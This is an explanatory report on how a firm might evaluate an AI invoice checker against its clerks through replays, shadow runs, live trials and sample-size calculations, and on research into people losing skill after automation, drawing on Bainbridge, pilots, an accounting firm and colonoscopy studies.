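A replay can't test the parts of the job that depend on a reply. If an AI asks a supplier for a missing page, as the clerk in Suchman's study did, nobody answers. Past invoices may also come from suppliers the firm no longer uses, or predate a change in how a supplier bills.

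### The shadow run

A shadow run uses invoices as they arrive, before any later paperwork could reveal the right answer. It also tests the AI on this month's suppliers, poor scans and the rush before the accounts close. The clerks have to work without seeing the AI's decisions, or the firm would be measuring their performance with AI help.

The firm should test exactly the set-up it plans to use. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, when the benchmark's operator ran it with standard software, and 99.9% with a different adapter. A vendor's demonstration with specially prepared software may differ just as much from the results the firm will get. If the vendor updates the model during the test, the results before and after the update come from two different systems.

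The test result also depends on where in the process the AI receives the invoice. If clerks have already rescanned a crooked page or filled in a missing order number, the AI is getting help it won't have once the clerks are gone.

Scoring every live invoice twice would cost more than the clerks' normal work, so the firm can instead examine those on which the clerk and the AI disagreed. It also needs to check a random sample of the invoices that both approved. Examining only the disagreements would show which of them was right each time, but it would miss any fault that neither caught, making both catch rates look too high.

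A shadow run is safe because it has no effect on the rest of the process, but this also means that comparing recorded decisions won't show what effects the AI would have in real use. If clerks usually take two days over an invoice and suppliers often send corrections in that time, an AI that approved the invoice in seconds would let the payment go out first. Colleagues may lose the clerks' notes they rely on to see why an invoice is on hold. Suppliers who get many mistaken queries may stop answering the valid ones. *More than Marketing?* cites a study of five AI tools in an American hospital, none of which matched the accuracy measured against experts' labels.

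### The randomised live trial

A live trial can fill that gap. The firm assigns some invoices to the AI at random, acts on its decisions, and leaves the rest to the clerks. Without random assignment, managers would tend to give the AI the simple invoices. The firm can then compare the two sets of invoices on the outcomes it cares about most, such as money lost, supplier complaints and time spent by the payments team.

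The AI's mistakes now cost money. The firm would be sensible to run the replay and the shadow run first, begin with small invoices from suppliers it trusts to refund overpayments, and write down in advance what result would stop the trial. Someone independent still has to look for faults among the invoices the AI approved, or the firm will not know that it should stop.

Randomising individual invoices can distort the comparison between the AI and the clerks. If half of a supplier's invoices go to the AI and half to clerks, a clerk may notice a wrong price and have it corrected at the source, which also prevents faults in the AI's half. The clerks will also have fewer invoices to check, so they may do better than they did before the trial. Assigning all of a supplier's invoices to either the AI or the clerks reduces the first problem, but the firm will need more invoices because faults from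 one supplier tend to be similar.

Even a good live trial will probably miss rare events, such as a large supplier changing its invoice layout. It also shows little about how well clerks would perform after a year away from the work, because they still do half of it during the trial.

### Better, or not much worse

A non-inferiority test allows the AI to be slightly worse than the clerks, up to the margin. In a superiority test, the firm tries to show that the AI is better. People often mistake a failed superiority test for evidence of equality. A test with only 20 faulty invoices may be too small to show a significant difference, even if the AI is much worse than the clerks.

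MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women, compared AI-supported reading of the scans with the usual practice, in which two radiologists read each one. Researchers counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings and which the earlier screening may have missed. In results published in 2026, there were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Allowing for chance, the true rate with AI could have been from 35% lower to 18% higher than without it. The researchers had set the non-inferiority margin at 20% higher, so AI-supported reading passed that test. It did not pass a test of superiority on this measure, because the range included no difference.

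The invoice firm has to base its margin on the consequences of extra faulty payments. With 200 faulty invoices a month, a margin of five percentage points means the director would accept up to 10 more faulty payments every month in exchange for what the AI saves. If those 10 would cost more than the saving, the margin is too wide. If the AI saves nothing, the firm has no reason to accept anything less than superiority.

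The firm also needs a separate limit on false alarms, because an AI can raise its catch rate by querying more invoices. Of the 10,000 invoices, 9,800 are sound, and an AI that queried 2% of the sound ones would raise 196 false alarms a month. The firm needs another limit on missed faults of the most harmful kinds, such as bills from suppliers that don't exist. A test that includes few of these bills can be misleading. If the AI catches all 30 in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%.

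Losses within the margin can also add up. Suppose the firm replaces its clerks with an AI that catches 81%, which is within the margin, and two years later replaces that AI with a cheaper one that catches 77%. Each change passes when compared with the previous system, but the firm is now eight points below its clerks. The firm has to compare every new system with the original 85%, or with a newer measurement of people if it has one.

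### How many faulty invoices the test needs

Suppose the clerks and the AI both truly catch 85%, and the firm uses the five-point margin. It wants no more than a 2.5% chance of passing an AI that is actually five points worse. It also wants an 80% chance of passing one that is just as good as the clerks, which statisticians call 80% power. If the clerks and the AI check separate groups of invoices, the standard approximation is:

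faulty invoices in each group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 800

The 1.96 comes from the 2.5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Each 0.85 × 0.15 measures how much chance affects the results of one group, and 0.05 is the margin. Because the margin is squared, halving it to 2.5 points would quadruple the number to about 3,200.

About 2% of invoices are faulty, so each group needs 40,000 invoices to include 800 faulty ones. The firm receives 10,000 invoices a month, so filling both groups would take eight months. If it assigned whole suppliers to groups instead of single invoices, it might need 40% more invoices, assuming five faulty invoices from each supplier and a correlation of 0.1 between them.

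A shadow run is much cheaper because the clerks and the AI check the same invoices. Any invoice that both catch or both miss makes no difference to the gap between them, so what matters is how often they disagree. If they disagree on 15% of the faulty ones, the calculation becomes:

faulty invoices = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 470

| Design (invented figures) | Faulty invoices | All invoices | Time at 10,000 a month |
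|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | 800 in each | 80,000 | 8 months |
| Same invoices, 15% disagreement | 470 | 23,500 | Just over 2 months |
| Same invoices, unrelated errors | 800 | 40,000 | 4 months |

The last row shows the risk of guessing the rate of disagreement. If the AI's misses were unrelated to the clerks' misses, the two would disagree on about 25% of faulty invoices, and the firm would need about 800 after all. A replay can give the firm an estimate of the rate before it decides how long the shadow run should be.

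### An AI that catches 184 of 200

Suppose the firm can afford only one month, decides this in advance, and accepts that the result may be inconclusive. With 200 faulty invoices and 15% disagreement, an AI exactly as good as the clerks would have only about a 45% chance of passing. In the event, the AI does better than that. It catches 184 of the 200, or 92%, while the clerks catch their usual 170. Their decisions might overlap like this:

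| Invented figures | AI caught | AI missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks caught | 158 | 12 | 170 |
| Clerks missed | 26 | 4 | 30 |
| Total | 184 | 16 | 200 |

The AI is seven points ahead, and the 95% range for the true difference runs from about one point to 13. The whole range lies above minus five, so the AI passes the non-inferiority test, and above zero, so it also passes the superiority test. The AI's own catch rate is still uncertain and could be anywhere from about 87% to 95%. A firm that had planned to collect 470 faulty invoices should not stop at 200 because it likes the result, since doing so raises the risk of passing a bad AI.

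The table also shows that if the firm had examined only the disagreements and the faults that the clerks or the AI caught, it would have found 196 faulty invoices but not the four that both missed. It would then have calculated a catch rate of 87% for the clerks and 94% for the AI.

The director should know that the AI missed 12 faulty invoices that the clerks caught, which the total of 184 doesn't show. If these were small pricing errors scattered among many suppliers, the firm has made a good trade. If all 12 came from one supplier whose invoices the AI can't read properly, the firm will lose money to that supplier every month, and a dishonest supplier might work out why and exploit it.

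AI is quite likely to make systematic errors of this kind. METR tested GPT-5, a 2025 model, on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the length at which it should have succeeded half the time. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An AI that catches 92% of faulty invoices may therefore do very well on most kinds of fault but miss one kind every time. The firm should sort the misses by supplier, type of fault and amount before it looks at the totals. If it finds a cluster, it can leave invoices of that kind with the clerks.

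### People alone, AI alone, and both together

The firm can't tell from catch rates alone how much an AI would add to the clerks' work. An AI might catch 170 of the 200 invoices, as the clerks do. If it misses the same 30, adding it gains nothing, but if it misses a different 30, together they could catch all 200.

In the shadow run, the clerks and the AI between them caught 196 of the 200, or 98%. The firm could get that result by having both check every invoice separately and holding any that either one queried, but it would still have to pay for all the clerks' work and deal with both sets of false alarms. Most firms would instead show the clerk the AI's suggestion and let the clerk decide. The 98% does not apply to that arrangement, which needs its own test, because a clerk might reject some of the AI's correct queries or stop looking for faults the AI hasn't flagged.

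The best-known evidence on combining people with AI is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. It covers 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses appeared in tasks where people chose between options, while the results for tasks where they created something suggested a gain. The combination tended to do well where people alone were better than the AI, and badly where the AI was better.

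Checking an invoice is a choice between approving and querying it, and in this example the AI is ahead, so both patterns suggest that a clerk with the AI's suggestions would catch less than the 92% the AI catches alone. But Margondai and colleagues note that most of the experiments predate the most capable language models, and that many used simple systems that sort cases into categories. The results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor prediction for any particular workplace.

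Newer studies have mixed results. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. This closely fits the older pattern, though the study used only a few written cases and a model that is now far out of date.

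MASAI had a better result for people working with AI. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, and had 44% fewer scans to read. The researchers had decided in advance how to divide the work. The AI scored each scan for risk, one radiologist read most of them, and two read those with the highest scores. Goh's doctors could use their chatbot however they liked. This may explain some of the difference in results, but the two studies involved different tasks and different kinds of AI. MASAI also had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI.

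The invoice firm can also test clerks working with the AI for little extra cost, because its replay already provides the clerks' past decisions and the AI's decisions on the same invoices. It can give each clerk a batch that a colleague originally handled, showing the AI's suggestions for a random half of the invoices and hiding them for the rest. Clerks who know they are being tested will probably be more careful than usual, and the firm can measure by how much from the half without suggestions. It should record how long the clerks take as well as what they catch. If clerks with suggestions catch 90%, the firm would be paying them to do slightly worse than the AI alone. If they catch 96%, the director has to decide whether eight more catches a month are worth the clerks' wages.

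## How people lose skill when they stop doing the work

Suppose the invoice firm buys the AI that caught 92% of faulty invoices in the shadow run and relies on one former clerk to notice if it fails and take over. The firm needs to know how much of her skill she will still have in a year or two.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known account of this problem. It is about industrial plants where automatic systems had replaced manual control, with some examples from aircraft. Designers often thought human operators were unreliable and tried to remove them, but they couldn't automate everything, so the operators did what was left. Usually they watched the automatic system and, if it went wrong, took over or called someone more experienced.

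Taking over from an automated system requires practised skill. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may have become a beginner again. If the plant then responds oddly, the operator can't tell whether the equipment is faulty or they have misjudged the controls. They also need to understand how the process behaves to work out what has gone wrong, and people find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely use.

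An operator who takes over must also know what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have time to do that.

Operators get both practice and up-to-date knowledge from controlling the plant, so they lose both when it is automated. They are also likely to have to take over when something is wrong and the usual actions won't work, which requires more skill than an ordinary day. Bainbridge concluded that automation gives operators a task that only someone still controlling the process could do. Calling a supervisor doesn't solve the problem if the supervisor is out of practice too.

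In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge warned that automated plants might depend on skills that later operators would not have. The people monitoring the plants at the time had often run them by hand. A firm could easily miss this problem. If its monitoring works well for five years, managers may decide that the arrangement is safe, even though it relies on skills that nobody in the firm is learning any more.

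Some operators seem to have understood the danger of losing their skill. Bainbridge knew of a plant where the operators would switch to manual control at night unless managers were present. She thought the operators valued their skill partly because it assured them they could take over if necessary.

### Whether the argument applies to an office

Bainbridge's argument depends on someone having to take over when the automation fails. She accepted that a plant can shut down automatically if doing so is cheap and simple. The invoice firm can stop all payments for a day or two without much harm, and for a longer failure it could hire outside bookkeepers or use a different AI. If it has arranged this in advance, it needs less skill from its own staff, though someone still has to notice the failure.

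An office clerk also needs less up-to-the-minute knowledge than a plant operator. A plant can change within seconds, but an invoice stays in a file with the order and the delivery record. The clerk in Suchman's study used the other papers in the file to work out what was on a missing page. A clerk who returns after a year can read the file too, although she won't know what colleagues never wrote down, such as which supplier often bills twice.

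The biggest difference is that a clerk has more time than a plant operator. Bainbridge ended her paper by observing that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. A clerk with a puzzling invoice can look up the contract or phone the supplier, so losing quick recall matters much less. This works for one invoice, but the firm receives about 500 every working day. If each check takes two minutes, one clerk can do about 225 in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, even at her old speed. She would fall behind by about 275 invoices a day and would soon be under as much pressure as a plant operator.

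A person who takes over invoices from the AI may or may not face abnormal conditions. If the AI is unavailable for a week, the invoices will be the usual ones and ordinary skill will be enough. She would need more skill to deal with a new kind of fraud.

Time to think is also useful only after someone notices a problem. An out-of-control plant often sets off an alarm, but an invoice the AI wrongly approved looks like any other paid invoice. The firm might find out months later from a supplier's account statement, or not at all. In an office, the loss of skill is therefore probably more dangerous because people miss failures than because they handle them badly.

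### How fast skills fade

Psychologists have studied forgetting for more than a century, mostly by training people in a task, stopping them from practising, and testing them again. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 178 results from this research, covering about 8,700 people. They measured each loss against the normal spread of scores:

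loss = (average score after training − average score after the break) ÷ standard deviation of individual scores

A loss of 1 means the average person now performs worse than about 84% of people did at the end of training.

| Time without practice | Number of results | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | None |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | 1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | 1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | 0.93 |
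| 29 to 90 days | 33 | 0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | 1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | 1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | 1.27 |

Losses were substantial at every interval beyond a day, but they did not rise steadily. The loss was smaller after two months than after one week, probably because the studies at each interval used different tasks and people. For the same reason, the table doesn't show a manager how one person's skill would decline over time.

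The article's closing discussion is also misleading about the loss after a year, which it gives as 1.4. A loss of that size means that about 92% of people at the end of training did better than the average person did after the break. The article instead concludes that the average person was performing at less than 92% of the earlier level, which sounds like a small decline.

The average loss was larger for cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions (1.15), than for physical tasks, which depend on things like strength and coordination (0.75). Checking an invoice is almost entirely cognitive. Arthur and colleagues also found a larger loss when researchers measured accuracy (1.00) than when they measured speed (0.32). A former clerk may therefore check invoices at nearly her old pace but miss more faults, and a manager who looks only at how many she checks will think she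 is doing fine.

Researchers measured speed in more than a quarter of the results for physical tasks, compared with about one in eight for cognitive tasks, so some of the apparent advantage of physical skill may come from how it was scored.

The figures are also a poor guide to how much an experienced clerk would forget. About 88% of the results came from laboratories, and half involved breaks of a week or less. Many of the learners stopped practising when they had only just reached an acceptable standard. Earlier reviewers thought that practice beyond this point was the best protection against forgetting, and a clerk with ten years' experience has had a lot of it. Arthur and colleagues couldn't test this properly because few studies reported how much extra practice people had.

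*Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis limited to skills relevant to organisations, also linked greater loss to longer breaks and heavier mental demands. It had no results for breaks longer than six months. Its estimate for breaks of three to six months was 0.71, about half of Arthur's, according to Tatel (2023) in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*.

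Tatel's own analysis is much larger, but it covers only skills that involve movement, such as medical procedures and typing. The published version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), estimates that after about 6.5 months without using a skill, people have lost half the accuracy they gained in training, and that after about 13 months they have lost half the speed they gained. An invoice firm can't simply adopt those figures. The analysis also had little evidence on long breaks. Of the 493 intervals Tatel counted, 44% were shorter than a week and only 14 were longer than a year.

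In early experiments on relearning, people rarely performed at their old level on the first attempt, but they regained it faster than they had first reached it. Tatel describes one researcher, Swift, who taught himself to type over 50 days in the early 1900s, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained himself in 11 days. A former clerk might therefore recover much of her skill after a few weeks of checking invoices, but the firm would have to manage with her reduced skill until then.

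### Sixteen airline pilots

Airline pilots resemble the invoice clerk more than most laboratory subjects do, because they mastered their work before automation took over much of it. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. They averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying experience. All had trained thoroughly in flying by instruments without automation, but only two still practised with all the main automatic aids switched off, and none practised navigating without the flight computer.

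The pilots' physical control of the aircraft held up fairly well. When they flew an arrival by hand from the basic instruments, they strayed too far from the assigned speed on 7 of 48 occasions, compared with 4 of 48 under full automation. That difference could easily be due to chance. In the busiest phase, when a pilot abandons a landing and climbs away, they made more speed errors with some of the automation on than with it all off.

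The 16 pilots did much worse when they had to keep track of the flight themselves. Nearly all could still operate the older radio navigation equipment, but they often failed to check where they were and what they had to do next. Four failed to set the course for the final approach, seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot finished without a significant navigation error.

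Casner and colleagues then secretly switched off the system that warns pilots about failed instruments, and introduced three faults. When the altimeter began to lag, every pilot said something was wrong, but only 11 looked at the other altimeters, which were working, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned height. When all the airspeed readings failed, 15 pilots slowed enough to set off the warning of an approaching stall, and half of them did so at least four times.

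The pilots could see that something was wrong, but many didn't go on to compare instruments and work out the cause. A clerk left in charge of the AI might similarly notice that a supplier's prices look odd but fail to compare them with the contract. Managers planning for an AI failure should not assume that someone who notices a problem can also diagnose it.

The study can't show how much skill the pilots had lost, because nobody had tested them before they began using automation, and there was no comparison group of pilots who had never used it. Pilots in full practice might also have failed to handle some of the faults. But the broad pattern agrees with a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe. After four months without flying, the pilots in that experiment still had good physical control, but their memory for procedures and their ability to track the flight had declined.

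The 747 pilots still spent about 600 hours a year in the cockpit, where they were supposed to check what the flight computer was doing. Those whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors, so Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots keep their mental skills if they actively follow the automation. The correlation doesn't prove this, because pilots who find navigation difficult might also be more easily distracted. If it is true, an invoice clerk who moves to other duties is more likely to lose her skills than the pilots, because she no longer even watches the work.

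### An accounting firm that forgot a task

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the case most like the invoice firm, a Northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees. Part of its work was keeping other companies' records of fixed assets, such as buildings, machinery and cars. An accountant depreciates each asset, which means spreading its cost over several years. In the firm's country, the rules for company accounts differ from the tax rules, so the accountant must track two sets of figures and the gap between them. If nobody adjusts for the gap, it can grow for years and become very hard to trace.

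Doing this by hand was slow, and in 2008 the firm bought specialised software. Accountants entered the price of each asset and chose a depreciation method, and the software calculated the rest. Its reports looked just like the official tax form, and the supplier updated it whenever the law changed. It could also explain its calculations. The firm appointed one accountant as the expert user, who attended outside courses and passed the knowledge on to colleagues.

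The software worked so well that the tax office, which had often written with questions about the firm's reports, almost stopped writing. When a letter arrived, an accountant called Mary (the names are pseudonyms) copied the software's suggested answer into her reply. The accountants rarely opened the explanations. Amy, another accountant, often stopped listening during internal training because the software already handled whatever the trainer was describing. Sue, who had 15 years at the firm and had known the task well, said that "you didn't have to think about anything at all". The accountants remained legally responsible for the reports throughout.

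In 2015, the managers decided to move everything onto one accounting system. They had no complaint about the fixed-asset software and did not realise how much the accountants depended on it. The new system had no equivalent function, so the accountants had to do the work in spreadsheets. The expert user disliked the decision and soon left.

Some months later, clients and the tax agency began to ask about figures that did not match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the two sets of depreciation. The old software had done this automatically, and Amy said the accountants hadn't known it needed doing. The firm had to call in consultants from the software's supplier to trace the errors and correct the reports. One accountant said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

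The accountants asked for the automation back, but the managers thought accountants should understand the task themselves, so the accountants had to relearn it. They studied old client records and tried to work out from exported spreadsheets how the software had reached its figures. They read tax law and the software's manual, and asked colleagues in other departments. The firm ran workshops with example cases, made outside training compulsory and had the accountants write their own manuals. By mid-2017 their skill was clearly improving, and the firm then tried to automate some of the repetitive parts again.

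The accountants had far more time to think than a pilot does, and they used it to recover. But the extra time did not help them notice the missing entries, because they no longer knew that these entries should exist. The firm's clients and the tax agency found the problem. An invoice firm may not have anyone outside to do this, because suppliers will complain if they have not been paid but may not report being paid twice.

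### Why nobody noticed

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss of skill as a loop. Accountants let software do a tedious task because that helps at once, whereas becoming good at the task takes a long time. Because nothing goes wrong, they become complacent. They pay less attention to what the software is doing, stop keeping up with the law, and check the software's reports less carefully. Their skill fades, and doing the task by hand becomes harder than it was at the start, which gives them even more reason to rely on the software.

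Because the software saved time and reduced errors, the managers also had no obvious reason to insist on training. They encouraged the other accountants to attend courses but did not require it, and never tested what they knew. With less pressure from their managers, the accountants paid even less attention.

The managers saw only good signs. Reports went out faster and contained fewer mistakes, and the tax office was satisfied. Measuring how well the accountants worked without the software would have warned the managers, but nobody did this while it was running. The built-in explanations may have worsened the loss of skill, because the accountants felt they could look things up whenever they needed to. The invoice firm's monthly reports could be just as reassuring, since they would cover the AI's results but not the former clerks' skill.

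The researchers conducted 25 interviews with 16 people between 2016 and 2020, but only four of them had lost skill themselves. The team had come to ask about automation in general and discovered the problem by accident, after the software was gone. Nobody had tested the accountants before 2008 or in 2015, so the evidence is people's memories of how much they used to know. It is also uncertain how long the firm used the software. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier report on the same firm, gives over a decade, while the 2023 article gives seven years.

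A single case also can't show how common the problem is. The team chose this firm because skill loss had already happened there, and firms that automated without trouble would have attracted less interest. Professional accountants later told the researchers that the explanation made sense, which is encouraging but doesn't test whether the loop operates elsewhere. The expert user also resigned, so it is difficult to say how much of the disruption came from that and how much from forgetting.

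Other research is mixed. The 2018 report cites one study of business-management software that found no deskilling, and another suggesting that workers who lose knowledge of a task may still perform well because they gain knowledge of the system. But at the accounting firm, knowing how to use the fixed-asset software was of little value once the software was gone.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that not every skill is worth keeping. Few drivers need to change gear by hand if all their cars are automatic. The accountants' skill mattered because they were still answerable for the tax reports and eventually had to produce them without help. Likewise, a former clerk's skill matters to the invoice firm for as long as it relies on that clerk to take over.

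### Workers who never learn the skill

Amy and Mary joined the accounting firm around the time the software arrived. They knew how to handle ordinary depreciation, but unlike Sue, they had never learned the finer points, because accountants learned those by working through difficult cases, which the software now handled. Their experience is an example of never-skilling rather than simply forgetting, although two people's recollections are weak evidence for how it works.

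Never-skilling, or failing to learn a skill in the first place, has a different cause from forgetting. Bainbridge argued that people develop a working knowledge of a process only by using what they know and seeing whether it works. She also argued that trainees taught theory in a classroom without suitable practice will understand little of it and soon forget it. By this reasoning, routine work also trains the people who do it, even if their employer sees it only as a cost.

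Before the AI arrived, a recruit at the invoice firm checked hundreds of sound invoices and learned what each supplier normally charged and how its bills usually looked, so she noticed when one was odd. She queried it and found out from the supplier's reply whether she was right. If the AI handles the routine invoices and passes only the difficult ones to people, a new recruit gets the difficult ones without the experience that would have prepared her for them. Bainbridge similarly wrote that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder.

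Software can slow this learning without taking over the whole job. The 2018 report describes Arnold and Sutton's theory, based on auditing, which predicts that knowledge in a field will grow more slowly if people rely on computerised decision aids for a long time. Several studies found that auditors who were long-term users knew less about the rules or about how to carry out the work, as the theory predicts. Such studies can't always distinguish people who forgot from people who never learned, and a firm needs to know the difference because the remedies differ.

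Someone who has forgotten a skill can usually relearn it faster than she first learned it, as Swift did with typing. A newcomer needs the full period of training, real cases to practise on, and someone who can tell her when she is wrong. The reassuring results about the pilots' physical skills don't apply to newcomers either, because Casner and colleagues warn that those results assume pilots first master the skills, and may no longer hold if airlines reduce the training.

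Forgetting begins soon after people stop practising, but never-skilling spreads through a firm as new staff replace experienced ones. Suppose the invoice firm had ten clerks at the handover and a fifth of those remaining left each year. After five years, only about three of the ten would still be there. They would be badly out of practice, but they would be the only people in the firm who could teach anyone else to check an invoice.

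## What studies of AI users have found about skill loss

The pilots and accountants relied on older kinds of automation, but researchers have since begun to measure how well people work without AI after a period of using it. Most of the evidence on experienced workers comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen, but the endoscopist still does the examination and decides what to remove, so the software assists with the procedure without fully automating it.

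### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

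The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points. Allowing for chance, the true fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

This was not a randomised comparison. Once the centres had the software, the appointment date determined whether the endoscopist used it, which is close to random. But nobody could randomise whether a patient came before or after it arrived, so anything else that changed that winter might explain the fall.

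Conditions at the four centres changed considerably between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. The busier endoscopists may have hurried, but the study has no record of how long they spent inspecting the bowel. Zhou (2025) points out in a published critique, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, that this could have significantly affected the result.

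The patients also changed, with their median age falling from 62 to 59 and the share who were men rising from 38% to 45%. Men tend to have more adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate, but younger people have far fewer. In this study, the endoscopists found an adenoma in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and in 15% of younger patients. The fall in the detection rate remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. But they could adjust only for what the centres had recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of the patients.

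Changes in the patients matter so much because the detection rate is the share of all patients in whom an endoscopist finds an adenoma, so it depends partly on how many patients have one. The researchers did not know that number. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of patients have an adenoma and endoscopists find it in 70% of those cases. The detection rate is then 28%. If only 32% of the next group have one, the rate drops to about 22%, even though the endoscopists are as good as before.

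Several other measures did not fall significantly. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but the drop could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, was almost the same, at 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after. The endoscopists found six cancers before and eight after. If they did lose skill, they may have missed mostly small growths, but advanced adenomas and cancers are so rare that a study of this size could easily have failed to detect a decline in finding them.

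The fall was also uneven. The five female endoscopists went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that chance could explain. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, where a group with an unusually good result tends to do worse next time because part of that result was luck.

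### What the AI appeared to add

In the Polish study, the endoscopists found an adenoma in 25.3% of patients on days when the software was on, a figure that deserves more attention from anyone planning to test an AI.

| Colonoscopies in the Polish study | Share of patients with an adenoma found |
|---|---|
| Without AI, before it arrived | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after it arrived | 22.4% |
| With AI, after it arrived | 25.3% |

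After the software arrived, detection was about three points higher with AI than without it, but still about three points lower than it had been before the software arrived. Someone who began measuring only after that point would see the improvement but not the overall decline.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the endoscopists had become worse at finding adenomas without AI, and that the same may have happened to doctors in randomised trials. If the doctors in a trial's comparison group have been using AI on other patients, they may perform below their old standard and make the AI look better than it is. Zhou replies that this is difficult to support without checking whether the comparison doctors in each trial had used AI. A simpler explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would explain why detection fell both with and without AI. We can't tell from the study how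 much of the fall came from the patients and how much from the doctors, but on either explanation, results collected after AI was introduced can't replace a baseline measured before it.

In a published letter with the same title as the article, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the fall but dispute what it means. They suggest that when software reliably spots growths, endoscopists may put less effort into this and more into other things, such as making sure the camera sees the whole bowel lining. They call this skill reallocation, and consider it unsafe only if the organisation fails to preserve the skills needed when the AI is missing or wrong. Such reallocation is possible, but the study did not measure any of the skills that might have improved.

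In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that the harm may be greater than the study suggests. They point out that its detection rate left out serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can lead to cancer. They also cite an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when using AI to inspect the bowel, and conclude that the endoscopists were waiting for the software's marks. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that the effect might be larger for serrated lesions. But they describe their study as "hypothesis-generating" and say the field still needs to find out whether the effect is real.

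### Longer studies that found no decline

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre for three years. The centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers matched patients examined with AI to similar patients examined without it, which left 4,712 cases, split evenly between the two groups. They tracked each group of endoscopists with a running total that rises when results beat a target and falls when they miss it.

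Endoscopists' detection of adenomas without AI did not decline. Those who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI was introduced improved over time, even in the rooms without it. For those who had started below 25%, detection without AI did not change.

The study covered three years and 4,712 cases, a far longer period than the three months in Poland and a much larger sample. But *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial that welcomed the result, notes that the study covered only one centre and no beginners, and that the research team included developers of the AI. The centre also had no group of endoscopists who never used AI, so the better endoscopists might have improved just as much without it.

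The editorial contrasts this with the Polish study. All 19 endoscopists in that study were highly experienced, so the editorial's claim that detection fell especially among less experienced ones is wrong. Doctors in both studies kept working without AI, the Japanese in rooms that didn't have it and the Polish on days when the software was off, so that practice does not explain the difference.

A dispute followed in February 2026 about what the Japanese endoscopists were finding. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that the group examined without AI had higher rates of large adenomas, high-grade adenomas (those closest to becoming cancer) and invasive cancers. They suggested AI might distract endoscopists with trivial growths, causing them to miss dangerous ones.

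*Reply to Henry and East* (2026), from the Japanese team, reports 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it, and 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it. It also gives percentages for the high-grade adenomas, 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it, which make the difference look much larger than the counts do. Each group had 2,356 patients, so these percentages can't both be shares of patients. They are probably shares of all the growths found. If AI helps endoscopists find many more small growths, the serious ones become a smaller share of the total even when endoscopists find just as many of them.

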